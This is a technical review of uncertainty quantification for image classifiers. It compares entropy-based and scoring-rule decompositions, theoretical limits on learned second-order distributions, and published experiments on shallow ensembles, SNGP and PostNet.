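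Computing the bias requires knowing π*, so it gives no estimator for new images. To get an estimate, Mucsányi and colleagues also have to replace the aleatoric term with average entropy. They measured the bias on ImageNet images labelled by several annotators, and the scores of most methods had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with it. A score can therefore track the bias to some extent without including a term for it.

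The epistemic term differs from mutual information in the direction of its KL divergence, which makes it more sensitive to extreme predictions. If the two heads' predictions for the disputed image moved to (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information would rise from 0.368 to 0.685, close to its limit of 0.693. The epistemic term, which is the expected divergence from the central prediction, would rise from 0.511 to 2.76, and it has no upper limit. Squared distance is the same in both directions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that only squared distance and its Mahalanobis version, which weights directions in space differently, have this symmetry.

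### What each method can supply

The cross-entropy baseline makes one prediction per image, so M is 1. The mean and central predictions both equal that prediction, average entropy equals entropy, and every disagreement score is zero. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) similarly concludes that any model that outputs a single distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty if that distribution is treated as exact. The zero follows from the formula, so it is not evidence that the network has learned the task well.

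The baseline can still supply entropy, maximum probability and the Dempster–Shafer score. A distributional method gives researchers more estimators to try, some of which need sampling.

| Quantity | Shallow ensemble | SNGP | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction, its entropy and maximum | Average over heads | Samples, or the mean-field formula | Closed form |
| Average entropy and mutual information | Average over heads | Samples | Closed form |
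| Average maximum probability | Average over heads | Samples | Samples |
| Central prediction | Softmax of the average logits | Softmax of the mean logits | Closed form |
| Divergence from the central prediction | Average over heads | Samples | Closed form |
| Variance of the probabilities | Variance over heads | Samples | Closed form |
| Variance of the logits | Variance over heads | Closed form | No logits |
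| Dempster–Shafer score | From the logits | From the logits | K/β₀ |

A shallow ensemble needs no sampling because its distribution consists of M vectors. SNGP gives the variance of the logits directly, but the softmax turns its Gaussian into a distribution without simple formulas. Using few samples lowers the estimated mutual information on average, because the entropy of the average of a few predictions tends to be lower than the entropy of the true mean.

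PostNet's Dirichlet distribution gives the average entropy as

ψ(β₀ + 1) − Σₖ (βₖ/β₀) ψ(βₖ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function from PostNet's loss. For the photograph of a cat with 100 pseudo-counts for "cat" and 0.5 for each of nine other classes, the entropy of the mean is 0.622, which splits into an average entropy of 0.587 and a mutual information of 0.035. For an image with no evidence at all, the three values are 2.303, 1.929 and 0.374.

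The central prediction averages log-probabilities, which is the same as averaging logits, apart from a constant that the softmax removes. For SNGP, the result is the softmax of the mean logits, so the Gaussian process variance has no effect on it. For a shallow ensemble, it is the prediction of one linear head with the averaged weights. If either method beats the baseline when scored by the entropy of its central prediction, the spread of its distribution cannot be the direct cause. Training may have produced better features or logits, for example.

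### Objections to entropy and mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but reject the usual interpretation of its terms. Their main example is a two-class problem in which a learner is uncertain about the probability of the positive class. They measure entropy in bits, so it cannot exceed 1.

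| Belief about the probability of the positive class | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal chances | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The uniform belief commonly represents complete ignorance. The second belief is more informative, because it rules out every probability except 0 and 1, but its mutual information is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. PostNet's result fits this, since most of its entropy counts as aleatoric even for an image with no evidence.

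The example supports that interpretation, but one of the standards behind it is too strict. Wimmer and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief. The strict version of another of their conditions requires it to rise whenever a belief spreads out around the same mean. No measure can satisfy both. Moving all the weight of the uniform belief outwards to 0 and 1 spreads it out and keeps its mean at 0.5, so under the second condition the two-point belief must have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one.

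They also claim that mutual information violates the second requirement, but their example does not test this because it moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and the requirement concerns a belief that spreads out around a fixed mean. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who all worked on the earlier paper, show that mutual information never falls when a belief spreads out this way.

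Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the probabilities lie as well as how widely they are spread. A belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.039 bits, while one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 has 0.043, although the intervals are equally wide. Whether this is a defect depends on whether equal differences in probability should count equally everywhere. Under cross-entropy, a given error increases the expected loss more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5, so a measure derived from that loss should vary with location. If equal widths should count equally, the variance of the probabilities can be used instead, since it is the same for both intervals.

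Average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, because it averages over predictions that may all be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues trained Laplace approximations and ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the data grew. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, it started high and fell. This suggests that a lack of data had raised the estimate, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

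The results also depended on the method. When Wimmer and colleagues gave irregular polygons to networks trained only on rectangles, almost only mutual information rose with the Laplace approximation, whereas both terms rose with the deep ensemble. The same estimator can therefore assign the same kind of unfamiliarity to different sources of uncertainty, depending on the distribution it receives.

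They also question adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total. Before any training, a learner should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, whatever the data. The difference would then be at most a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

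*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats average entropy as an estimate of the entropy that would remain after infinite data, and mutual information as an estimate of the entropy that would disappear. With little data, these estimates can be very poor. In some earlier experiments, assuming that all the entropy would disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information. In the same experiments, though, mutual information was better than entropy for choosing which images to label next. The paper suggests that mutual information tracks how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next label, which is a shorter-term quantity than the effect of infinite data.

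Even the true irreducible part depends on what information the input contains. For example, a sharper photograph might show what a blurred animal is. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the uncertainty that more information in the input would remove and the uncertainty that would remain.

### Deriving a score from a loss

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) generalises the entropy split by deriving total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from any proper scoring rule the user chooses. It treats each probability vector in the second-order distribution as a possible true class distribution. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the mean prediction, averaged over these possible distributions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain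 if the user knew the true distribution before predicting, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | H(π̄) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| Squared error (Brier) | 1 − Σₖ π̄ₖ² | Average of 1 − Σₖ πₖ² | Average squared distance from π̄ |
| Zero-one | 1 − maxₖ π̄ₖ | Average of 1 − maxₖ πₖ | Average probability lost by choosing the top class of π̄ |

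The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one. Under this loss, the maximum-probability scores are the total and aleatoric uncertainty, which justifies using them when a user only cares whether the label is right. For squared error, the epistemic score is the variance of the probabilities multiplied by the number of classes.

All three losses rank the ambiguous, disputed and clear images the same way. Their rankings can differ when the differences between heads are smaller, as the epistemic scores for two other images show.

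| Predictions of the two heads | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the heads differ more in their probabilities but predict the same class, so the zero-one score is zero. In the second, they differ less but predict different classes. Hofman and colleagues point out that the zero-one score can be zero even when the heads' confidence varies widely. This is acceptable if the user acts only on the label, but not if the probabilities also matter.

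The objection about conflict and ignorance also applies to these scores. With squared error, epistemic uncertainty is 0.17 for the uniform belief between 0 and 1, and 0.5 for the belief that the probability is either 0 or 1. Every score in the family is at least as high for the second belief as for the first, because none of them decreases when a belief spreads out around a fixed mean.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) extends the family by varying what stands in for the truth and for the model. With cross-entropy, treating individual predictions as possible truths and the mean as the model gives mutual information. Reversing the roles gives reverse mutual information. Comparing every prediction with every other gives the expected pairwise KL divergence, which is the sum of the first two. For the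 disputed image, the three values are 0.368, 0.511 and 0.879. If the mean takes both roles, the result is always zero, as it is for a single network.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that the pairwise KL divergence is sensitive to disagreement but unstable, since one head that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the score. The pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares both predictions with their midpoint, which keeps every term bounded. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of predictions. This hardly matters for ten heads, but 1,000 SNGP samples require about a million comparisons per image.

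For some tasks, deriving the score from a loss makes it clear which score to use. Hofman and colleagues argue that a classifier that rejects uncertain images should use the total uncertainty derived from the loss on which it will be judged. The accuracy–coverage area is based on counting errors, so the matching score is one minus the highest class probability in the mean prediction. The baseline can also compute this score.

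OOD detection has no such loss. Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge that their derivation assumes every input has meaningful class probabilities, and they give the example of a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Neither label is correct, so the expected loss has no clear meaning, and researchers have to choose the estimator by experiment.

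## What proofs say about the learned spread

Mutual information and the other disagreement scores measure the spread of a second-order distribution. They measure epistemic uncertainty only if that spread reflects how poorly the training data determine an image's class probabilities. The training data give no direct way to check this, because they include a label for each image but not its true class probabilities.

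Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, set two minimum requirements for a spread that represents epistemic uncertainty. As the training set grows, the expected uncertainty should fall at some point and never rise. With unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true class probabilities. Whether training can meet these requirements depends on the loss. Some losses average the predictions and then score the mean, while others score each prediction and then average the scores.

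### A loss on the mean prediction

The cross-entropy of the mean prediction is −log π̄_y, where y is the label. It depends on q only through the mean, so two distributions with the same mean have the same loss on every image. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the Dirichlet parameters (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give "cat" a mean probability of 0.9, so both have a loss of 0.105 if the label is "cat". The standard deviation of that probability is 0.09 for the first and 0.009 for the second. More training images would determine the mean more precisely but would not favour either spread.

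The mean puts an upper limit on the spread. A probability is never smaller than its own square, so if its mean is m, its variance is at most m − m². With m = 0.99, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.1, but with m = 0.5 it can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The loss therefore constrains the spread least on images where the mean is near 0.5, which are also the images where a user has the most reason to ask whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

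### A loss averaged over the predictions

The alternative is the expected cross-entropy, which averages −log π_y over all the predictions π in q. Suppose the labels of an image follow the true probabilities π*. Averaged over those labels, the loss is

E_q[−Σₖ π*ₖ log πₖ] = H(π*) + E_q[KL(π*‖π)]

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the loss is lowest when q puts all its mass on π*.

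That is the right answer with unlimited data, but the same reasoning applies to a small sample, with the observed label frequencies in place of π*. If ten images have identical features and seven of them are cats, the best q puts all its mass on a probability of 0.7 for "cat". With only one image, the best q puts all its mass on a probability of 1 for that image's label. Bengs and colleagues prove that, without a regulariser, the optimum is a single point for any amount of data and any loss that is convex in the probabilities.

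Methods of this kind therefore add a regulariser, usually −λH(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the second-order distribution itself. If the network can output any distribution for these images, and p̂ₖ is the observed frequency of class k, the best q has a density proportional to the product of the terms πₖ^(p̂ₖ/λ). This is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

βₖ = 1 + p̂ₖ/λ

Starting from a flat Dirichlet, the ordinary counting update gives βₖ = 1 + N p̂ₖ after N labels. Minimising the regularised loss gives the same formula with 1/λ in place of N, so the learned spread matches that of a sample of 1/λ labels, regardless of the actual number of labels. The table shows the standard deviation of the probability of "cat" when 70% of the labels are "cat".

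| Number of labels | Counting update | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.00001 | No regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |

No fixed λ meets both requirements, since any positive value leaves some spread after unlimited data, and zero leaves none after a single label. Bengs and colleagues note that λ could shrink as the data grow, but then the developer would be setting the uncertainty instead of the model learning it. The right value would also be hard to choose, because it depends on the number N of training images that are informative about the image being classified, which is what the spread was supposed to reveal.

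Their coin-toss simulations appear more favourable to the regulariser than their conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease with more data. In the simulations, uncertainty does decrease for every λ of 0.1 or more. The entropy for a fair coin at λ = 0.1 fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, on a scale where a uniform distribution scores 9.97 and a single point scores 0. The likely reason is that the simulations applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, whereas the loss they analyse applies it to every example, as PostNet's does. Applying it once would explain why settings with the same ratio of tosses to λ gave almost the same entropy, such as 6.53 for both 100 tosses at λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses at λ = 10.

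### Whether a better loss could exist

These results concern particular losses. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) considers all losses that compare a second-order distribution with a label. It shows that none of them can make an honest report the uniquely best one, whereas cross-entropy does this for ordinary probabilities.

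The label probabilities under a belief q depend only on its mean. The earlier images A and B have the same mean prediction, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), although the plausible predictions agree for A and conflict for B. Each label therefore has probability ⅓ under either belief, so any given report has the same expected loss under both. This means no loss can make A's distribution the only best report under A's belief and also make B's the only best report under B's belief.

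Observations of the true probabilities would solve the problem, but Bengs and colleagues point out that such data cannot exist because each image has only one fixed set of true probabilities. They conclude that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the model reports. The counting update works this way, with the flat Dirichlet as its prior.

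### Consequences for the three methods

Both results apply to shallow ensembles, because the proofs allow any second-order distribution, including a finite set of heads. Training each head with its own loss amounts to minimising the expected cross-entropy, which favours identical heads. Applying the loss to the heads' mean prediction leaves their disagreement undetermined, up to the limit set by that mean. Neither loss makes the disagreement depend on the number or similarity of the training images.

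SNGP largely avoids the problem because it computes its variance from the training features instead of learning it by minimising a loss. For fixed features, each additional training image can only lower that variance, which meets the first requirement. But the training loss still shapes the features, and the held-out cross-entropy used to set the kernel amplitude depends on the variance only through the mean prediction. Under the mean-field formula, logits of (2, 0) with no variance give the same probabilities as logits of (4.44, 0) with a variance of 10. Minimising the held-out loss can therefore soften the trained logits by a useful amount without showing that the variance measures ignorance.

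PostNet trains with the expected cross-entropy, and its usual λ pushes the pseudo-counts on each training image towards about 100,000, far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. The class count in PostNet's formula does not prevent this. If the training set doubles, the encoder can spread each class over twice the volume, which halves the density and leaves the pseudo-counts and the loss unchanged. The absolute amount of evidence therefore depends mostly on λ and the encoder. However, the total evidence over the latent space is fixed for a given training set, which is a reason, independent of the loss, to expect less evidence far from the training images.

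### Ranking without a faithful spread

Defenders of these methods can reply that most users only need a ranking. OOD detection, for example, depends only on the order of the scores. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), who criticise evidential methods, accept this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* and think it probably explains why the methods do well at OOD detection. They suggest that the scores may act as estimates of density in feature space. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when evidential methods succeed at such tasks, they do so despite quantifying uncertainty poorly.

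Spreads of the wrong size could still rank images correctly if training distorted them all in the same way, but the proofs allow a different distortion for each image. With a loss on the mean, a network could give one image the parameters (9, 1) and another (900, 100), or the reverse, at the same loss. Training therefore guarantees neither the size of the scores nor their order. A useful ranking must come from something else, such as PostNet's density or SNGP's kernel, and only an experiment can show whether it works on photographs.

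Some uses also depend on the size of the spread. PostNet and SNGP use it to compute their class probabilities, so it affects calibration. For the earlier photograph of a cat, multiplying all the pseudo-counts by ten raises the mean probability of "cat" from 0.88 to 0.95. A developer deciding whether more labels are worth their cost also needs the absolute size of the spread, since a ranking only shows which images to label first.

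### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues proposed a way to test the size of the spread directly. They imagine collecting a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary network on it, recording its prediction for an input, and repeating this many times. They call the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. It shows how uncertain the prediction remains with a training set of that size. A second-order model trained on one of those sets should ideally output a distribution close to the reference distribution.

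Building the reference requires a supply of new data, so the experiment used an artificial two-class problem. Each input was a single number x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training sets had 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and the reference came from training 100 ordinary networks, each with two small hidden layers. The evidential networks had the same architecture but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet for two classes. All the networks were evaluated for x between 0 and 1, so half of that range contained no training data.

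| Training loss | Without a regulariser | With an entropy regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy | Almost a single point; parameters still growing after 15,000 passes through the data | Wider, but far from the reference, especially where there were no data |
| Cross-entropy of the mean | Wider, but very different from one run to the next | Much less variation between runs |

These results match both derivations. The expected loss pushed the distribution towards a point. With the loss on the mean, the spread depended on chance, as 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples showed. Jürgens and colleagues also tried six regulariser weights from 0 to 0.5 and measured the average distance between the learned and reference distributions. The distance stayed fairly large at every weight, both inside and outside the range of the data.

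They explain this by describing the regulariser as a budget. A given λ fixes the total uncertainty across the training examples, and nothing makes that total match the reference. Their theorem is weaker than the experiment. It proves only that a mismatch exists for some λ and some input, so it does not rule out a well-chosen λ that comes close on a particular problem.

Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference depends on the network and the optimiser, so it is not a true measure of ignorance either. The test also used small networks with a plain output layer, and no images. It did not include PostNet's density model, which is meant to widen the distribution away from the training data, so the poor results in the half of the range without training data do not apply to PostNet. They are stronger evidence against plain evidential deep learning, where nothing constrains the pseudo-counts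 in that half.

### Bias and missing variance

Even a learned spread that matched the spread across retrained networks would miss some epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the common methods leave out systematic error and some of the variation that comes from the choice of training data. They argue this for regression, where each network predicts a value f̂(x) and a noise variance σ̂²(x).

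If every network makes the same mistake, their predictions agree and the epistemic estimate is low. The error does not disappear but turns up as noise. The learned variance is fitted to squared errors, so its expected value is

E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

where f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true noise. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network reports a noise variance of 0.10. The model then treats an error that a better network could correct as irreducible.

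The other omission follows from splitting the variance of a prediction ŷ between the training set D and the random choices γ, such as the starting weights:

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

The first term is the variation between training runs on the same data, and the second is the variation between datasets. All the members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement measures only the first term.

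Jiménez and colleagues tested this on an artificial curve that is hard to fit at one end and noisy at the other. For the reference, they trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets. The table shows the average epistemic variance.

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
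| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble fell well short of the reference. With 100 examples, its average bias was 0.147, larger than the standard deviation of about 0.08 that its variance implies. Training on resampled data, which should capture some of the variation between datasets, did not help. Leaving out that variation can't explain the whole gap, because the random choices in training contributed more than the choice of dataset at almost every point.

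Jiménez and colleagues write that every method they evaluated falls below the reference, but in their figures three approximations to a Bayesian posterior over the weights exceeded it with 100 examples, two of them by a factor of 50 or more. They attribute these high values to a failure to learn the curve. They also recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, but the same figures show that an estimate can be too high.

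They did not test shallow ensembles, SNGP or PostNet, but the argument about variance should apply at least as strongly to these methods, because each trains a single backbone on one dataset. The argument about bias also applies to classification, through the bias term of the Bregman decomposition.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a standard for binary classifiers that can be tested with labels. It applies regardless of how the model produced its second-order distribution. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution q, the share in the positive class equals the mean of q. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs only by their mean prediction.

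For example, suppose a model gives each of 2,000 images a mean probability of 0.8, with a narrow distribution for half of them and a wide one for the other half. If 95% of the first half and 65% of the second are positive, the overall rate is 80%, so the model passes the ordinary test but fails the epistemic one, which requires 80% in each half.

Hoarau shows that the condition is equivalent to another one, in which the average squared error of a prediction π drawn from q, measured against p, equals the variance of q. This sounds like a test of the spread, but the squared error splits into two parts:

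E_q[(p − π)²] = (p − π̄)² + Var_q(π)

The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, which leaves p = π̄. An ordinary network with no spread is therefore epistemically calibrated if its probabilities are calibrated in the usual sense. The condition groups inputs by spread but does not constrain the size of the spread.

The same holds for the error measure that Hoarau derives from the condition. Before the approximations needed to estimate it, this measure is the average of (p − π̄)². On CIFAR-10, recast as ten two-class tasks, Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method that drops individual weights did well on it. Random forests did worst among the methods the measure was designed for. The ranking reflects how trustworthy the means are within each group, and it includes none of this report's three methods.

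Hoarau also proves what he calls an impossibility theorem: in an epistemically calibrated model, once the mean is known, the spread gives no further information about the label. The proof is short because the definition already requires the label's frequency to equal the mean, whatever the spread. He relates the theorem to the argument about bias, since the spread of a calibrated model cannot indicate a systematic error in its mean.

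The theorem implies that a disagreement score can predict correctness better than the mean prediction only where the mean is miscalibrated in a way that the spread reveals. In the example of the 2,000 images, the spread helps find errors because the mean of 0.8 is wrong for both halves. With the means corrected to 0.95 and 0.65, a score based on the mean alone would find the same errors.

The theorem applies only to the labels of inputs drawn from the distribution on which calibration is defined. It does not extend to OOD detection, where an image from a new class has no correct label. The spread may therefore still help to detect such images, even in a calibrated model.

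## What the inventors' own experiments found

The people who invented these methods ran the first experiments to test whether a second-order distribution helps to detect unfamiliar images. The table compares the designs of those experiments.

| | TreeNets, 2015 | SNGP, 2020 | SNGP, 2022 | PostNet, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet-style; Network in Network | Wide ResNet-28-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10; ResNet-50 for ImageNet | Small convolutional network; VGG16 |
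| Training images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| OOD images | None | SVHN; the other CIFAR set | The same, but none for ImageNet | Clothing, Japanese characters, SVHN; inputs on an abnormal scale |
| Main rivals | Single network; separately trained ensemble | Baseline, dropout, deep ensemble, DUQ | Baseline, dropout, deep ensemble | Dropout, prior networks |
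| Runs | 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Score for OOD detection | None | Dempster–Shafer for every method | Maximum probability for every method | Maximum probability; also total evidence or variance, depending on the method |
| Metric for OOD detection | None | AUPR | AUROC | AUPR |

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a score ranks the images of one chosen group above all the others. A perfect ranking gives an AUPR of 1, and guessing gives a value equal to that group's share of the test images. AUPR values therefore depend on the mix of images and are not comparable with AUROC values.

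Experiments like these can show that a method works when its inventors implement it. To show that it beats a well-tuned ordinary classifier, the inventors would also have to give that classifier the same tuning and the same choice of estimators. Liu and colleagues did not compare SNGP with temperature scaling, although SNGP tunes a constant of its own that has a similar effect. Charpentier and colleagues left the cross-entropy baseline out of their main comparison.

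### Shallow ensembles: accuracy only

Lee and colleagues wanted more accurate ensembles and did not measure uncertainty. They trained TreeNets on ImageNet and varied how many layers the branches shared. The table gives the accuracy of the mean prediction for five branches of the AlexNet-style network.

| Shared layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (five separate networks) | 59.5% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.6% |
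| First two | 59.3% |
| First three | 58.4% |
| First four | 57.7% |
| First five | 55.3% |
| All (a single network) | 56.8% |

Sharing one or two layers did not reduce the ensemble's accuracy, but sharing more reduced it steadily. With five shared layers, the ensemble was less accurate than a single network. Current shallow ensembles share even more layers.

The results differed for the second network, Network in Network. Every split that Lee and colleagues tried reached an accuracy between 65.5% and 65.7%, compared with 64.1% for separate networks and 58.9% for a single one. Each branch was also two to three percentage points more accurate than a separately trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shared layers learn better features because they receive gradients from every branch. If so, the gain came from more accurate members rather than from more disagreement between them.

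They also compared training losses, this time on ensembles of whole networks.

| Training data | Single network | Separate losses | Loss on averaged logits | Loss on averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four members | 77.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, four members | 60.2% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet-style), five members | 56.8% | 59.9% | 56.6% | 49.8% |

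In every comparison, ensembles did better when each network was trained on its own loss than when the networks were trained together on their averaged probabilities. With the averaged loss, four networks were no better than one on CIFAR-10, and five were clearly worse than one on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues blame numerical instability for part of this, since their gradients became unreliable when probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Working with logarithms throughout can avoid that problem. But Jeffares and colleagues later found a gap of more than five percentage points between the two methods on ImageNet with a newer network, so instability is probably not the whole explanation.

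Mucsányi and colleagues train their shallow ensemble with the loss on averaged probabilities, so the original experiments give that design little support, even on accuracy. Those experiments also did not include linear heads on a fully shared backbone or evaluate any uncertainty score.

### SNGP in 2020

Liu and colleagues began with two toy problems, each with two classes of points in a plane, and mapped each method's uncertainty. They plotted the variance of the logits for SNGP, but for dropout and deep ensembles they plotted how close the predicted probability was to 0.5. In these maps, SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the data, while the other methods were uncertain only near the decision boundary. Some of this contrast came from the difference in scores, because when Liu and colleagues redrew all the maps using the predicted probability, the decision boundary had a stronger influence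 on SNGP's uncertainty too.

On photographs, SNGP's inventors used the Dempster–Shafer score for every method. They chose it because it worked better for distance-aware models, so the choice favours SNGP. Dropout used ten samples and the deep ensemble had ten members. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, including versions of SNGP with only one of its two changes.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error on corrupted images | SVHN (AUPR) | CIFAR-100 (AUPR) | Milliseconds per image |
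|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Dropout | 96.0% | 0.116 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 27.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

SNGP detected both kinds of unfamiliar image better than a deep ensemble did, in about a sixth of the running time. Neither of its two changes alone improved calibration on corrupted images, but together they reduced the calibration error from 0.153 to 0.090. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP again did better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. It scored 0.923 on SVHN and 0.801 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.888 and 0.780 for the deep ensemble and 0.882 and 0.745 for the baseline.

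The baseline's score of 0.781 on SVHN after training on CIFAR-10 looks anomalously low. All the other methods detected house numbers better when trained on CIFAR-10 than when trained on CIFAR-100, but the baseline did worse. Spectral normalisation alone appears to raise the baseline's score by 0.19 with CIFAR-10 training, but made no difference with CIFAR-100. An unusually weak baseline result would explain this better than a large benefit from spectral normalisation, and the 2022 results also support that explanation.

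### SNGP in 2022

For the second paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network but replaced SNGP's sampling with the mean-field formula, tuned its kernel amplitude for each dataset, and scored every method by its maximum probability. The table gives calibration error on corrupted images and AUROC for OOD detection.

| Method | CIFAR-10: calibration error | SVHN | CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100: calibration error | SVHN | CIFAR-10 as OOD |
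|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.258 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Dropout | 0.099 | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.146 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.268 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.059 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

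SNGP still beat the baseline throughout, but its lead in OOD detection was modest. The lead was largest on SVHN, where SNGP also beat the deep ensemble. The ensemble did better when the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR set, which resembles the training data more closely. The improvement of 0.003 over the baseline in the last column is too small to matter in practice.

Almost all of the gain came from the Gaussian process layer. Spectral normalisation alone did not improve OOD detection, and adding it to the Gaussian process layer did not clearly help in any column. The only sizeable difference, 0.846 against 0.835, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.02). In 2020, however, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer clearly reduced calibration error on corrupted images, from 0.175 to 0.090 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.166 to 0.117 on CIFAR-100.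 The tuned kernel amplitude may explain why the results differ, because it lets the output layer correct overconfidence on its own.

Spectral normalisation seems to matter more on data other than photographs. In an experiment on requests to a chatbot, the AUROC for detecting requests outside the system's scope was 0.897 for the baseline, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer, and 0.969 with both the layer and spectral normalisation.

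The large improvements in calibration are hard to interpret because the tuned kernel amplitude acts much like a temperature. Without a temperature-scaled baseline, the results don't show how much of the improvement requires a Gaussian process. SNGP also trained for 250 epochs at a reduced learning rate, whereas the standard recipe for this network uses 200. If the other methods followed that recipe, some of the difference may come from the training schedule.

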